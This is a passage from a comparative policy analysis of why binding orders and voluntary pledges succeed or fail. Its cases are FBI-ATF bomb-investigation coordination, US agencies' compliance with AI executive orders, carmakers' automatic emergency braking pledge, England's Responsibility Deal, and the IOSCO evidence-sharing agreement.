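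The department ordered that only ATF-certified bomb-detection dogs be used, "as soon as practicable". The FBI's uniformed police complied, but more than 80 per cent of its explosives specialists rarely or never used these dogs. The FBI objected that they were not available in every city, and preferred the guidelines of a separate working group. Over five years, the FBI and the department's research institute gave that group about $509,000, so the department was paying to develop an alternative to the standard it had ordered.

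Officials did carry out parts of the memorandum. The department's chief information officer delivered a study of the databases in November 2004, and the agencies exchanged their policies on protecting special events. These were limited tasks, and neither agency had to give up anything it wanted to keep.

### The Deputy Attorney General

Ashcroft had expected disputes between the two agencies and told the Deputy Attorney General to settle them. One arose within weeks in Dodge City, Kansas. FBI agents responding to a domestic dispute obtained a confession, found several pipe bombs, and investigated for hours without telling ATF. An FBI supervisor later explained that headquarters wanted field offices to respond aggressively to anything that could be terrorism.

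The federal prosecutor for Kansas, Eric Melgren, failed to reconcile the agencies and asked the Deputy's office what the memorandum meant. By 10 September 2004 an official there had told him that ATF had jurisdiction unless and until someone determined that the incident was related to terrorism. Melgren also asked whether leaving that determination to a task force meant, in practice, leaving it to the FBI. The official replied that the department had chosen the task forces so that a joint body would decide. In April 2009 ATF supplied 30 of the task forces' 4,142 full-time members.

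Melgren passed the answer on to the local chiefs. The Deputy's office never issued it to other prosecutors or to the two agencies as a whole, although it would have settled the main ambiguity in a sentence. In central Washington, the field offices followed the opposite rule, with ATF deferring to the FBI until someone ruled out terrorism. Either default could have worked nationally, but the department did not impose one.

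In November 2006 a new Deputy, Paul McNulty, asked the review group to check on progress. The group told him in January 2007 that he didn't need to decide on jurisdiction, because local chiefs had resolved each disagreement. That may help explain why he made no decision on it. But the group also asked his office to resolve disputes over bomb data, training and dogs, and attached papers setting out each agency's position. The office resolved none of these disputes. Eighteen months later, after informal prompting from the Deputy's office, the agencies signed the 2008 MOU, which covered none of the three disputes and gave the Deputy no role in settling future ones.

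Four people held the post between 2004 and 2009, and several officials told the auditors that the office provided much less leadership after James Comey left in 2005. Turnover is a plausible reason for the neglect, though probably not the only one. Any ruling would also have taken something from an agency that had fought for it, while delay mostly hurt agents and local police.

The Deputy's office had to settle a disagreement and enforce decisions already made. The wording on which agency leads hid the disagreement, because an FBI agent and an ATF agent could each claim to be obeying it. Closer monitoring would not have helped, so the office had to choose between them. Ashcroft had already made the decisions on incident reports and the training board. The office had to notice that the FBI had reported nothing and that the 90 days had passed, and then insist on compliance. The instructions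 on dogs and courses needed both clarification and enforcement, because the FBI said their wording was unclear. The FBI had raised this by January 2007, and the office did not answer.

### The department's reply

The Deputy's office replied for everyone in October 2009. It agreed "in concept" with all 15 of the auditors' recommendations, which included new rules on which agency leads and a formal procedure for settling disputes. It also defended the agencies' record, pointing out that they had jointly investigated 192 explosives cases between 2003 and 2008 and recommended them for prosecution, and that ATF had trained more than 3,000 people on its database in the past year. The office was not convinced that a single database was the best use of resources.

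The 192 joint cases are a small part of the total. The auditors put the annual average at about 830 bombing cases for ATF and 590 explosives cases for the FBI, which over six years gives:

192 ÷ (6 × 1,420) ≈ 2 per cent

The auditors classed all 15 recommendations as unresolved, because the reply contained no specific plans for carrying them out.

The department also pointed to a joint office it had set up in April 2009 under a presidential directive on terrorist bombs. The FBI led the office, and its members had agreed that dog teams needed uniform training standards. The auditors answered that nobody had yet put those standards into practice and the office could not impose a decision on an agency that disagreed.

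A more detailed reply followed in January 2010. Glenn Fine, the Inspector General, told a House subcommittee in *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2010) that the department had formed four working groups from the FBI, ATF and the Deputy's office. They were to reach consensus or, if the agencies still disagreed, draw up options for the department to decide. Fine thought the department was taking the recommendations seriously, but he repeated the audit's warning that the competition would probably persist without forceful leadership. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2010), for the six months to the end of March, mentions the working groups but no new directive on which agency leads.

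## Binding orders on AI inside the US government

The FBI and ATF disregarded parts of Ashcroft's memorandum on bomb investigations, even though it was an order from the head of their department. That case involved only two agencies, which were rivals. Federal rules on AI allow a broader test of whether a lack of legal force explains the implementation gap. Presidents and Congress gave binding instructions to dozens of agencies, and researchers at Stanford University twice checked whether the agencies had followed them.

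### How an executive order binds agencies

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Presidents have set much of federal AI policy through these orders, from research priorities in 2019 to the testing of frontier models in 2026. The orders often leave the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies are run. OMB sets them out in a memorandum, which agencies must also follow.

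Officials who work under the president have a duty to obey a lawful order. The president can dismiss political appointees who don't, and OMB can raise the matter when it reviews an agency's budget. The president's control over independent regulators such as the SEC is weaker and more disputed.

Outsiders can do very little if an agency misses a deadline in one of the orders on AI. Like most modern executive orders, these orders include a clause stating that they create no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. White House staff are best placed to respond to a missed deadline.

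A statute is harder to ignore, at least in theory. The president cannot repeal it, and Congress can question officials or attach conditions to their agencies' funding. A court can sometimes order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but only if someone harmed by the delay sues. Few people could show that they were harmed because the government had no job category for AI specialists.

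### The requirements of 2019 and 2020

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examines two of President Trump's executive orders and one statute. The order of February 2019 concerned American leadership in AI, including research and regulation. The order of December 2020 set principles for agencies' own use of AI. The AI in Government Act, enacted the same month, required guidance, specialist staff and a centre of expertise to support agencies' use of AI.

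The researchers looked in each text for instructions, such as an official "shall publish" a report, and assessed 45 of them. They searched public sources in October and November 2022. They counted a requirement with a deadline as implemented if the agency had produced the result, even late. For continuing duties with no particular product, they looked for public information that strongly suggested the work was under way. They classed a requirement as "not known" if public reporting was absent or unclear, often because nobody had told the agency to report.

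| Law | Requirements | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

The paper's main text gives 11 implemented requirements, but its detailed results add up to 12. This discrepancy matters less than the 26 requirements in the middle column, whose status is unknown. If agencies had quietly carried out all 26, the implementation rate would be 84 per cent. The study therefore shows how little outsiders could verify, and sets a lower limit on how many requirements agencies implemented.

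The statute had the worst record, as agencies missed all four of its deadlines. The Office of Personnel Management had to give Congress a plan for an AI job category by May 2021. By July 2022, it had to create the category and estimate how many AI staff agencies needed. OMB had to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021, and agencies had to publish plans for following it by April 2022, which they couldn't do because OMB had not issued the guidance. Six requirements are too few to show that statutes work worse than orders, but they do not support the idea that stronger legal force brings better compliance.

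Deadlines made failures easier to see, and all seven confirmed failures involved requirements that had one. But agencies had verifiably carried out about a quarter of the requirements whether or not they had a deadline (7 of 26 with one, 5 of 19 without). Within the two orders, requirements with deadlines did somewhat better (7 of 22, against 4 of 17), but the four failures under the statute cancelled out the difference.

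### Agency plans and AI inventories

Two of the requirements applied to many agencies at once, so the researchers studied them separately. The 2019 order gave OMB until August 2019 to advise agencies on regulating AI, and agencies with regulatory powers then had to publish plans for following the advice. OMB issued its memorandum in November 2020, more than a year late. The plans were due in May 2021, after the president who signed the order had left office. In November 2022 the researchers could find plans from only 5 of 41 agencies.

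The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and described four regulatory actions it was planning. The Department of Energy wrote "None" under every heading of its plan, which still counted as published. The Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft and cars, did not publish a plan.

The figure of 41 is an estimate because nobody had published a list of the agencies the order covered. The researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee but got no answer, so they counted cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development. Some of the 41 may never have had to publish a plan, and officials at a small regulator could honestly have been unsure whether theirs did.

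The 2020 order required agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. It exempted independent regulators and the defence and intelligence agencies. Of the 220 remaining agencies and sub-agencies, 168 (76 per cent) did not appear in any inventory. Many of them may not have used AI, and the order did not make clear whether they had to report that. A fairer measure of the failure comes from the 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier study had found to be using AI. Of these, 23 (47 per cent) had published no inventory.

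Some published inventories were incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security left out Customs and Border Protection's facial recognition system for travellers, even though the agency had a public website about the system and had published six privacy assessments of it. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses of AI from three offices, but another of its offices had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Some of those projects may have been left out because the order exempted research.

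Lawrence and colleagues attribute these results mainly to weak capacity. Agencies lacked technical staff, money and committed leaders, and vague definitions of "AI" and "agency" made compliance harder. The researchers do not rule out that officials doubted an order signed in a president's last weeks would survive, or neglected work that seemed remote from their agency's mission. The federal weather and ocean agency, by contrast, listed 36 uses of AI, and the researchers suggest that this helped it show why it needed more funding.

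The study did not measure staffing or expertise, so its explanation is an inference. Later events suggest that attention mattered too. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, published an inventory or an explanation. They are unlikely to have hired many AI experts in those few months, so a shortage of experts explains incomplete inventories better than missing ones. Public criticism or pressure from the White House may have led the agencies to publish what they could have published earlier. All but one of the agencies known to have published an inventory in this period were among the 24 large agencies whose financial management OMB has had extra authority over since 1990.

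### The order of 2023

President Biden signed a much longer order on AI in October 2023. In March 2024 OMB followed it with a memorandum on agencies' own use of AI. Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish either a compliance plan or a written determination that it neither used nor expected to use the kinds of AI covered.

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 86 per cent of larger agencies had published a plan or determination by 20 October 2024, less than four weeks after the plans were due. The paper contrasted this with the 12 per cent under the 2019 order.

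These percentages have different denominators. The 86 per cent is 30 of 35 agencies, which were the 24 over which OMB has extra authority and 11 others with at least 1,000 staff. The 12 per cent comes from a list that includes bodies as small as the Postal Regulatory Commission. Across all 86 parent agencies, the 2024 rate falls to 64 per cent (55 of 86), and 13 of those 55 had only to state that they had no covered AI. The 2024 memorandum also covered how agencies would manage their own AI, whereas the 2019 order covered how they would regulate other people's.

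The agency lists in the two papers allow a closer comparison, because 19 of the 24 large agencies also appear among the earlier 41.

| The same 19 agencies | Published a plan | When the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2019 order | 5 (26%) | 18 months after the deadline |
| Under the 2023 order | 19 (100%) | Less than a month after the deadline |

The improvement was therefore real, but greater legal force cannot explain it, because in both cases the duty came from an executive order and an OMB memorandum. The comparison doesn't prove that legal force is useless, since nobody asked the same agencies to publish the same plans voluntarily.

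### What the plans and appointments show

More agencies described their plans for governing AI than explained how they were carrying them out. Of the 42 agencies that published plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, and 31 described how they would collect information on AI uses from their sub-agencies. Twenty-five said they had developed guidance for staff on generative AI, but only 9 explained how they were putting safeguards into practice.

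All of this comes from the agencies' own descriptions. Wang and colleagues measured formal compliance and could not assess whether it was effective. After interviewing chief AI officers, they warned of "compliance theater", in which agencies satisfy the rules without exercising much leadership. A plan is evidence, at most, that an agency has reached the stage of implementation where procedures change. To find out whether conduct changed, an evaluator would have to count, for instance, the risky systems an agency had tested, corrected or switched off.

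The appointments were a partial success. Of the 35 larger agencies, 33 had publicly named a chief AI officer. Across all 266 agencies and sub-agencies, 80 had done so, although others may have told OMB without announcing it. Of the 80 officers, 71 already held another senior post, most often chief information officer. Such an officer knows the agency's systems and colleagues, and a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time post. But officers at larger agencies said the workload could strain someone with two jobs.

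Many agencies named an officer to answer for the work without giving that person the time or budget to do it. In their budget requests for 2025, only 20 agencies asked Congress for staff to support the officer. Outside the Department of Defense, the average request for the officer's operations was $270,000. The Department of Commerce described AI governance as "broadly unfunded".

### Why compliance improved

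In 2024 OMB issued its own memorandum on time, so agencies had something to comply with. A deadline alone was not enough, since the 2019 plans had one too.

The instructions were also clearer. The 2024 memorandum used a statutory definition of "agency", came with a template and specified the web address where each agency should publish its plan. An agency without AI had to say so in writing, so outsiders could treat silence from any agency as a failure to comply. However, OMB did not say whether sub-agencies needed their own plans.

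Naming an officer probably helped, but it did not guarantee a plan. Of the 11 large agencies outside the group of 24, nine had named an officer but only six had published a plan or determination, so at least three had an officer and had published neither.

White House attention is harder to measure. The president who signed the 2023 order was still in office when the plans fell due, and a new White House council oversaw the work. AI had also become a prominent public issue after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The pattern of compliance fits the idea that White House attention mattered. All 24 agencies under OMB's closer supervision published plans, compared with 6 of the 11 other large agencies and 25 of the remaining 51. The 11 all had at least 1,000 staff, so they were not too small to write a plan. Most are independent bodies, which the White House controls less. However, the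 24 had additional duties under the memorandum, which gave them more reason to prepare.

The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue guidance by October 2021, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found in December 2023 that there was still no government-wide guidance on acquiring and using AI. After the president set a new deadline, OMB issued guidance on agencies' use of AI within five months of his order and more than three years after the Act took effect.

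Public tracking made official claims easier to check. A government website, AI.gov, listed chief AI officers and compliance plans. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, a project of Stanford's AI institute, HAI, followed 150 requirements in the 2023 order. Ninety days after the order, the White House claimed to have completed 21 requirements that were due, but the researchers could confirm only 11. After 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69. Agencies may have completed the rest without making the work public.

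GAO had better access because its auditors could obtain agency documents and interview officials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 requirements due by the end of March 2024 and rated all of them "fully implemented". This is good evidence that the central offices carried out their assignments, but weaker evidence about the rest of the government. The auditors chose requirements with clear deliverables from an order that contained more than 100, and a handful of central bodies such as OMB were responsible for all 13. Two of the 13 only required officials to "consider" something.

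A requirement could be counted as "fully implemented" even if it was met late. The General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, had until January 2024 to issue a framework for deciding which new technologies to prioritize in security reviews of cloud services, but did not issue it until 27 June. According to Wang and colleagues, the White House had claimed that no deadline under the order was missed, which is hard to reconcile with this delay.

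All of these conditions changed between the two orders, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Clear instructions and a White House that followed up are the most plausible main causes, because their absence also explains many of the earlier failures.

### Rescission and replacement

President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. That April, OMB replaced its memoranda on using and buying AI. Agencies that then stopped following the old rules were not in breach, because an executive order lasts only as long as a president wants it to.

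Much of the system survived, including the requirements that agencies have a chief AI officer and publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. Congress had required the inventories by law in December 2022, so the president could not have abolished them alone. That legal force did more to preserve the inventory requirement than it had done to make agencies comply with it. The chief AI officers remained because the new administration chose to keep them.

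GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 current requirements with government-wide scope or implications in laws, executive orders and OMB memoranda. They include duties under the 2019 and 2020 orders, which are still in force. The larger agencies also had to publish an AI strategy by 30 September 2025. GAO released its list three weeks before that deadline and intended it to describe the duties, not to test compliance.

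The report does show slow progress on older duties. In 2023 GAO had made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting federal AI requirements. By July 2025, only three of those agencies had carried out any, completing four between them. One of the three, the Department of Transportation, had finally sent OMB its plans for following OMB's guidance. Rule changes may have made some of the recommendations outdated, but agencies were slower to deal with this backlog than to file their plans in 2024.

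OMB's April 2025 memorandum set a more demanding deadline for 2026. Agencies had one year to apply minimum safeguards, including testing before use and human oversight, to AI systems with serious effects on people's rights or safety. They had to stop using systems that did not comply, unless the chief AI officer granted a waiver. The agencies' published strategies cannot show whether they complied, because the evidence is in the records of individual systems. Even full compliance might leave some privacy risks in place. GAO reported in 2026 that OMB's guidance did not fully address them, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*.

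## Industry promises on car braking in the US and public health in England

A government that wants companies to change their products usually needs a law or regulation, which can take years, so some governments ask for a promise instead. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their new cars in the United States, and by the end of 2023 all of them had reported doing so. In England, hundreds of companies and other organisations signed health pledges from 2011 under the Public Health Responsibility Deal, but evaluators found that much of the promised work was probably under way before they signed.

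When a company promises to do what it already intends to do, it can easily keep the promise, but the public gains nothing from it. This problem affects both cases, including the successful one.

### What the carmakers promised

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In September 2015 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, challenged the industry to make AEB standard. Ten carmakers agreed that month and another ten by 17 March 2016, when IIHS (2016) and NHTSA announced the full commitment. The 20 companies made more than 99 per cent of the cars sold in the US.

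According to NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016), the 20 automakers committed to making automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard on "virtually all" cars and light trucks of up to 8,500 pounds (about 3.9 tonnes) by 1 September 2022. Heavier trucks, up to 10,000 pounds, had until September 2025. In later reports, "virtually all" meant at least 95 per cent of the vehicles a company produced.

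The companies had until the end of the production year that began in 2022, not just until its first day. NHTSA's 2020 update gave the final date as 31 August 2023, so the five companies that finished last were on time.

The technical standard was low. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) explains that IIHS drove cars toward a target at 12 and 25 miles per hour. A system passed if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in either test, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approached at 25 mph and hit the target at 15 could pass. The system also had to give the driver a warning that met some of NHTSA's existing timing requirements. It did not have to detect pedestrians. Carmakers attested that their own systems met the standard, and they could leave out vehicles with manual gearboxes until the production year that began in September 2024.

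### The yearly figures

Each company filed an annual report in a public docket, and NHTSA and IIHS published the results by maker. Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, helped monitor progress. The table shows the percentage of light vehicles with a qualifying system in each production year, which ends on 31 August.

| Carmaker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
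| Tesla | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100* | 100* |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BMW | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99* | 99* |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+* |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
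| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96* |
| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
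| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

An asterisk marks a figure carried over from an earlier report, and "95+" means only that the company had met the target.

Among companies that reported sales figures for both years, the share of vehicles with AEB rose from less than a third in 2017 to about half in 2018, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. Ford's share then rose from 6 to 65 per cent in a single year, while Fiat Chrysler's stayed at 10. Fiat Chrysler hadn't broken the commitment, which set no milestones before the final year, but the published figures made the delay embarrassing. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022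 target* (2019), David Friedman of Consumer Reports named four companies that he said were "letting their customers down" and warned that further delay would show the need for mandatory standards.

Jaguar Land Rover's zeros are misleading. Consumer Reports found that automatic emergency braking was standard on all of the company's 2021 models, but the company had not reported that its systems met the performance requirements, so none of them counted. Some of its jump to 60 per cent the following year may reflect paperwork or adjustments to existing systems.

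In December 2023 IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) announced that all 20 companies had kept the promise, meaning that each had fitted a qualifying system to 95 per cent of its vehicles in at least one production year. Companies could stop reporting once they had met the target, so several of the final figures were old. A company could also fall below the target after meeting it, as Honda did in 2022 because of supply problems. Still, few new cars lacked a qualifying system by 2023, whereas most of those sold in 2017 had lacked one.

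Progress on heavier vehicles was much less even. In the year to August 2023, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan fitted AEB to all their vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, Ford to 78 per cent, Stellantis to 47 per cent and General Motors to 6 per cent. The original announcement said AEB would be standard on virtually all of these trucks by September 2025, but by 2023 IIHS described the 2025 target as 95 per cent of a company's entire production. Heavy trucks are a small part of that total, so General Motors already met the target even though 94 per cent of its heavy trucks lacked AEB.

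### The binding rule

In November 2021, Congress told the Transportation Department to set minimum standards for crash-avoidance technology. NHTSA published the resulting final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), on 9 May 2024. In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) describe the rule's requirements and trace the dispute that followed.

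| | 2016 promise | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down by 10 mph in one low-speed test, or by 5 mph in two | Avoid a collision altogether at up to 62 mph, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them by day and in the dark, and brake at up to 45 mph |
| Vehicles covered | 95 per cent of each company's light vehicles, with later dates for some types | All new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds |
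| Deadline | Production year to August 2023 | September 2029, or 2030 for small manufacturers |

NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai, asked the agency to reconsider. NHTSA granted parts of the request in November 2024 but left the rule largely unchanged. The Alliance went to court in January 2025, and the following month the court agreed to suspend the case while the new administration reviewed the rule.

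On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that systems in 2025 models performed poorly at high speeds and in low light in the agency's preliminary tests. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, blamed slow technical progress. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that NHTSA's parent department was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

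The two sides disagree about whether carmakers can meet the rule. The Alliance called it "practically impossible" with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, and warned that companies might withdraw some models. In Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*, William Wallace answered that NHTSA had already shown that the standard was feasible. The agency's tests and Wallace's claim could both be right even if most cars on sale fall short of the standard, since one good system can show that it is achievable.

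Companies that had kept an easy promise were thus resisting a harder legal duty, which suggests they kept the promise partly because it cost them little. The promise's low demands also limited what it achieved. In 2025, Consumer Reports accepted that nearly all new cars had some form of AEB, but said many systems did not work reliably at higher speeds or protect pedestrians at night.

### The Responsibility Deal in England

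The Department of Health launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011, when ministers preferred agreements with business to new regulation. Food and drink companies, retailers, employers and other organisations chose from a list of collective pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. They submitted delivery plans and annual progress reports, which the department published. Several health organisations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, refused to sign the alcohol pledges, partly because they considered the pledges neither specific nor measurable.

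Companies that signed the salt pledge agreed to meet targets for particular types of food by the end of 2012. The calorie pledge let companies choose among changing recipes, shrinking portions, informing customers and adjusting their marketing, so two companies could keep it in ways that weren't comparable. Under the pledge on artificial trans fats, a company declared that it had already removed them or would do so by the end of 2011. This was easy to check, but a company that had removed them years earlier could also sign.

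The department funded an independent evaluation by researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Cécile Knai, Mark Petticrew and colleagues published the results for the food pledges in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (2015). They read the companies' plans and progress reports and judged whether each action in them was already under way regardless of the deal. They found that 37 per cent of the actions clearly were and another 37 per cent possibly were. About a quarter looked new, though some companies might have taken those steps without the deal.

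These percentages depend on documents the companies wrote themselves. Progress reports were often missing or lacked detail, and their formats varied so much that the researchers struggled to tell what companies had done. A badly written plan could make new work look old, or old work look new. Some companies may also have started early because they expected the deal. Even if only the actions in the "clearly" category were old, more than a third of the food programme added nothing.

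Knai and colleagues also compared the pledges with research on what improves people's diets. The food pledges left out the most effective measures, such as changing prices, restricting marketing and cutting sugar. They reached a similar conclusion about the alcohol pledges, because the best-supported ways to reduce harm from alcohol are to make it more expensive and harder to obtain. Even full compliance would therefore probably have had modest effects.

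The best evidence on health concerns salt. Anthony Laverty, Chris Kypridemos and colleagues examined national surveys of salt intake in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake, cardiovascular disease and gastric cancer burdens* (2019). Between 2003 and 2010, men's average intake fell by about 0.20 grams a day each year, and women's by 0.12. After 2011 the yearly fall slowed to 0.11 grams for men and 0.07 for women. After three years at the slower rate, men were eating more salt than the earlier trend would have predicted:

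3 × (0.20 − 0.11) = 0.27 grams a day

The researchers put this difference into a simulation of the English population. They estimated that the deal had led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018.

Those estimates assume that salt intake would have kept falling at its earlier rate. The decline might have slowed anyway, because manufacturers probably made the easiest cuts first. The comparison still shows that voluntary action can coincide with faster progress. Before 2011 the Food Standards Agency also relied on voluntary salt targets, but it set them as a regulator at arm's length from ministers and publicly pressed companies to meet them.

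### Why the results differed

The carmakers promised one action that outsiders could count. Jaguar Land Rover's case shows that even this needed a precise definition. With that definition, NHTSA and IIHS could rank 20 companies in a single table. In England, evaluators had to interpret hundreds of plans that described different actions in different terms.

Because the carmakers' promise had a final date, anyone could see from the yearly figures how far General Motors had to go and how long it had left. The English salt pledge also had a date and a number, but progress on salt slowed, so these were not enough to make a promise effective.

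Outside monitoring was stronger in the American case, although the carmakers reported their own figures. Consumer Reports separately tracked which models had AEB as standard, and IIHS tested cars on its own track. IIHS also had a reason to keep asking about carmakers that fell behind, because the insurers that fund it save money when there are fewer crashes. In England, the Department of Health published the companies' reports, but it also sponsored the deal and had an interest in its success.

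Commercial interests may matter more than any of this. A carmaker can advertise AEB and win better safety ratings with it. IIHS and Consumer Reports already rewarded it, and NHTSA had announced in December 2015 that it planned to include AEB in its ratings. A brewer that persuades customers to drink less, by contrast, loses sales. Unlike English food companies, the carmakers also did not have to fear that a rival outside the agreement would undercut them by leaving the system out, because the 20 companies in it covered almost the whole market.

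Automatic emergency braking was also spreading before the promise could have had much effect. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had it on nearly all their vehicles in the first reporting year, which began less than six months after the full commitment. The US and English cases differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the outcomes.

### How much of the braking result was additional

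NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the promise would make AEB standard three years sooner than regulation could. IIHS calculated that this would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries during those three years. By 2019 it had raised its estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries prevented by 2025. These figures are projections based on IIHS research, which found that AEB with a collision warning halves rear-end crashes.

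The three-year figure compares the promise with a regulation. Measuring what the promise added requires comparing it with what carmakers would have done without either. If they would have reached 95 per cent only a year later on their own, most of the crashes in the original estimate would have been prevented anyway.

The promise may not even have been faster than regulation would have been. NHTSA's rule takes effect in 2029 at the earliest, six years after the carmakers finished installing basic systems, but it requires far better ones. NHTSA might have issued a simpler rule for low-speed braking much sooner if it had started in 2016. The promise may also have reduced the pressure on NHTSA to regulate, which would have delayed better systems and offset some of the time saved on basic ones.

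Judging by the yearly figures, the promise probably had most effect on the companies that were furthest behind. Stellantis went from 43 to 96 per cent in the year to August 2022, and General Motors, Porsche and Maserati each rose by about 25 percentage points in the final year. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had almost nothing left to do. Toyota reached 90 per cent in 2018, five years before the deadline, which suggests that competition and safety ratings mattered more to it than the promise did.

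In the year General Motors fitted AEB to 98 per cent of its light vehicles, it fitted the system to 6 per cent of its heavier ones, for which the deadline was two years later. The gap suggests that the deadline mattered, although heavier trucks have different buyers and may be harder to equip. Mercedes-Benz is evidence against this, because it went from fitting AEB to none of its heavier vehicles to fitting it to all of them in 2023, well before the deadline.

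The late companies meanwhile faced growing pressure from regulation. In 2021 Congress required a binding standard, and NHTSA proposed one in May 2023. Carmakers tend to add equipment when they redesign a model, so some of the late increases may also reflect when new models were due.

A rough calculation for General Motors shows how much depends on the counterfactual. Suppose the company built 2.8 million light vehicles in the final year, as it had in 2017. If its share would otherwise have stayed at 73 per cent, the promise put AEB on this many more vehicles:

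2.8 million × (0.98 − 0.73) = 700,000

If the share would have reached 90 per cent anyway, the figure falls to 224,000. The promise probably gave some people AEB a year or more early if they bought from the companies slowest to adopt it, but made little difference to people who bought a Tesla or a Mercedes.

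## Securities regulators' agreement to share evidence across borders

Securities regulators, which police share and derivatives markets, depend on each other far more than the 20 carmakers did, since each carmaker could keep its promise on automatic braking without the others' help. No regulator has the power to investigate across borders alone, so each has to ask foreign counterparts for evidence (Silvers 2021, *Does Regulatory Cooperation Help Integrate Equity Markets?*).

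Since 2002, most securities regulators have been able to request evidence from each other under a single agreement, the multilateral memorandum of understanding (MMoU) of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Signatories use it thousands of times a year, even though it creates no legal duties and they, unlike the FBI and ATF, have no common superior.

Before 2002 some regulators had built up networks of two-party memoranda, which IOSCO (2022) calls cumbersome. For 130 regulators to cover every pair in this way, they would need:

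130 × 129 ÷ 2 = 8,385 agreements

### What a regulator must be able to supply

Suppose someone buys shares two days before a takeover bid, through a broker abroad and in the name of a company registered there. The regulator investigating the trade needs to know who ordered it, who paid and who owns the company, but all the evidence is in the other country.

Under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002), a foreign regulator should be able to obtain records that reconstruct a trade, including money moved through bank and brokerage accounts. These records should identify the account holder, the broker, and the price, time and amount of the trade. The regulator should also be able to find out who really owns or controls a company, and to take statements from witnesses.

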